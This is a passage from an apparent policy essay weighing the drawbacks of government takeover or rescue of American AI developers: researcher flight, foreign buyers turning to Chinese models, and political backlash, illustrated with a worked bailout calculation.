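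Tighter control also has drawbacks. Each time Washington restricts an American model, foreign customers have more reason to choose Chinese models that they can download and keep. The Cairo Review also argues that Beijing has held back from taking over its developers partly because a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and work more slowly. Staff can still leave after a government takes over the company and its data centres. Schneier and Sanders would pay them on civil service scales and let anyone who objected leave, which would help any private or foreign rival still able to pay more.

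Firmer backing could also hurt developers. Leicht supports government help for AI as a whole, such as faster permits and even some sharing of financial risk, but warns developers against overstating how indispensable they are. When one company seems to want public money to secure its position against rivals, voters and officials may turn against support for the whole industry. Leicht observes that after the "backstop" remark, critics treated even OpenAI's unrelated request for a wider chip tax credit as a bailout.

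This warning may not restrain the developer that most needs it. A company close to bankruptcy would receive the whole benefit of a rescue but share the political damage with its rivals. If a rescue were worth $50 billion to the company and the backlash cost it and four rivals $15 billion each, the industry would lose $25 billion overall, but the failing company would still gain $35 billion by asking.
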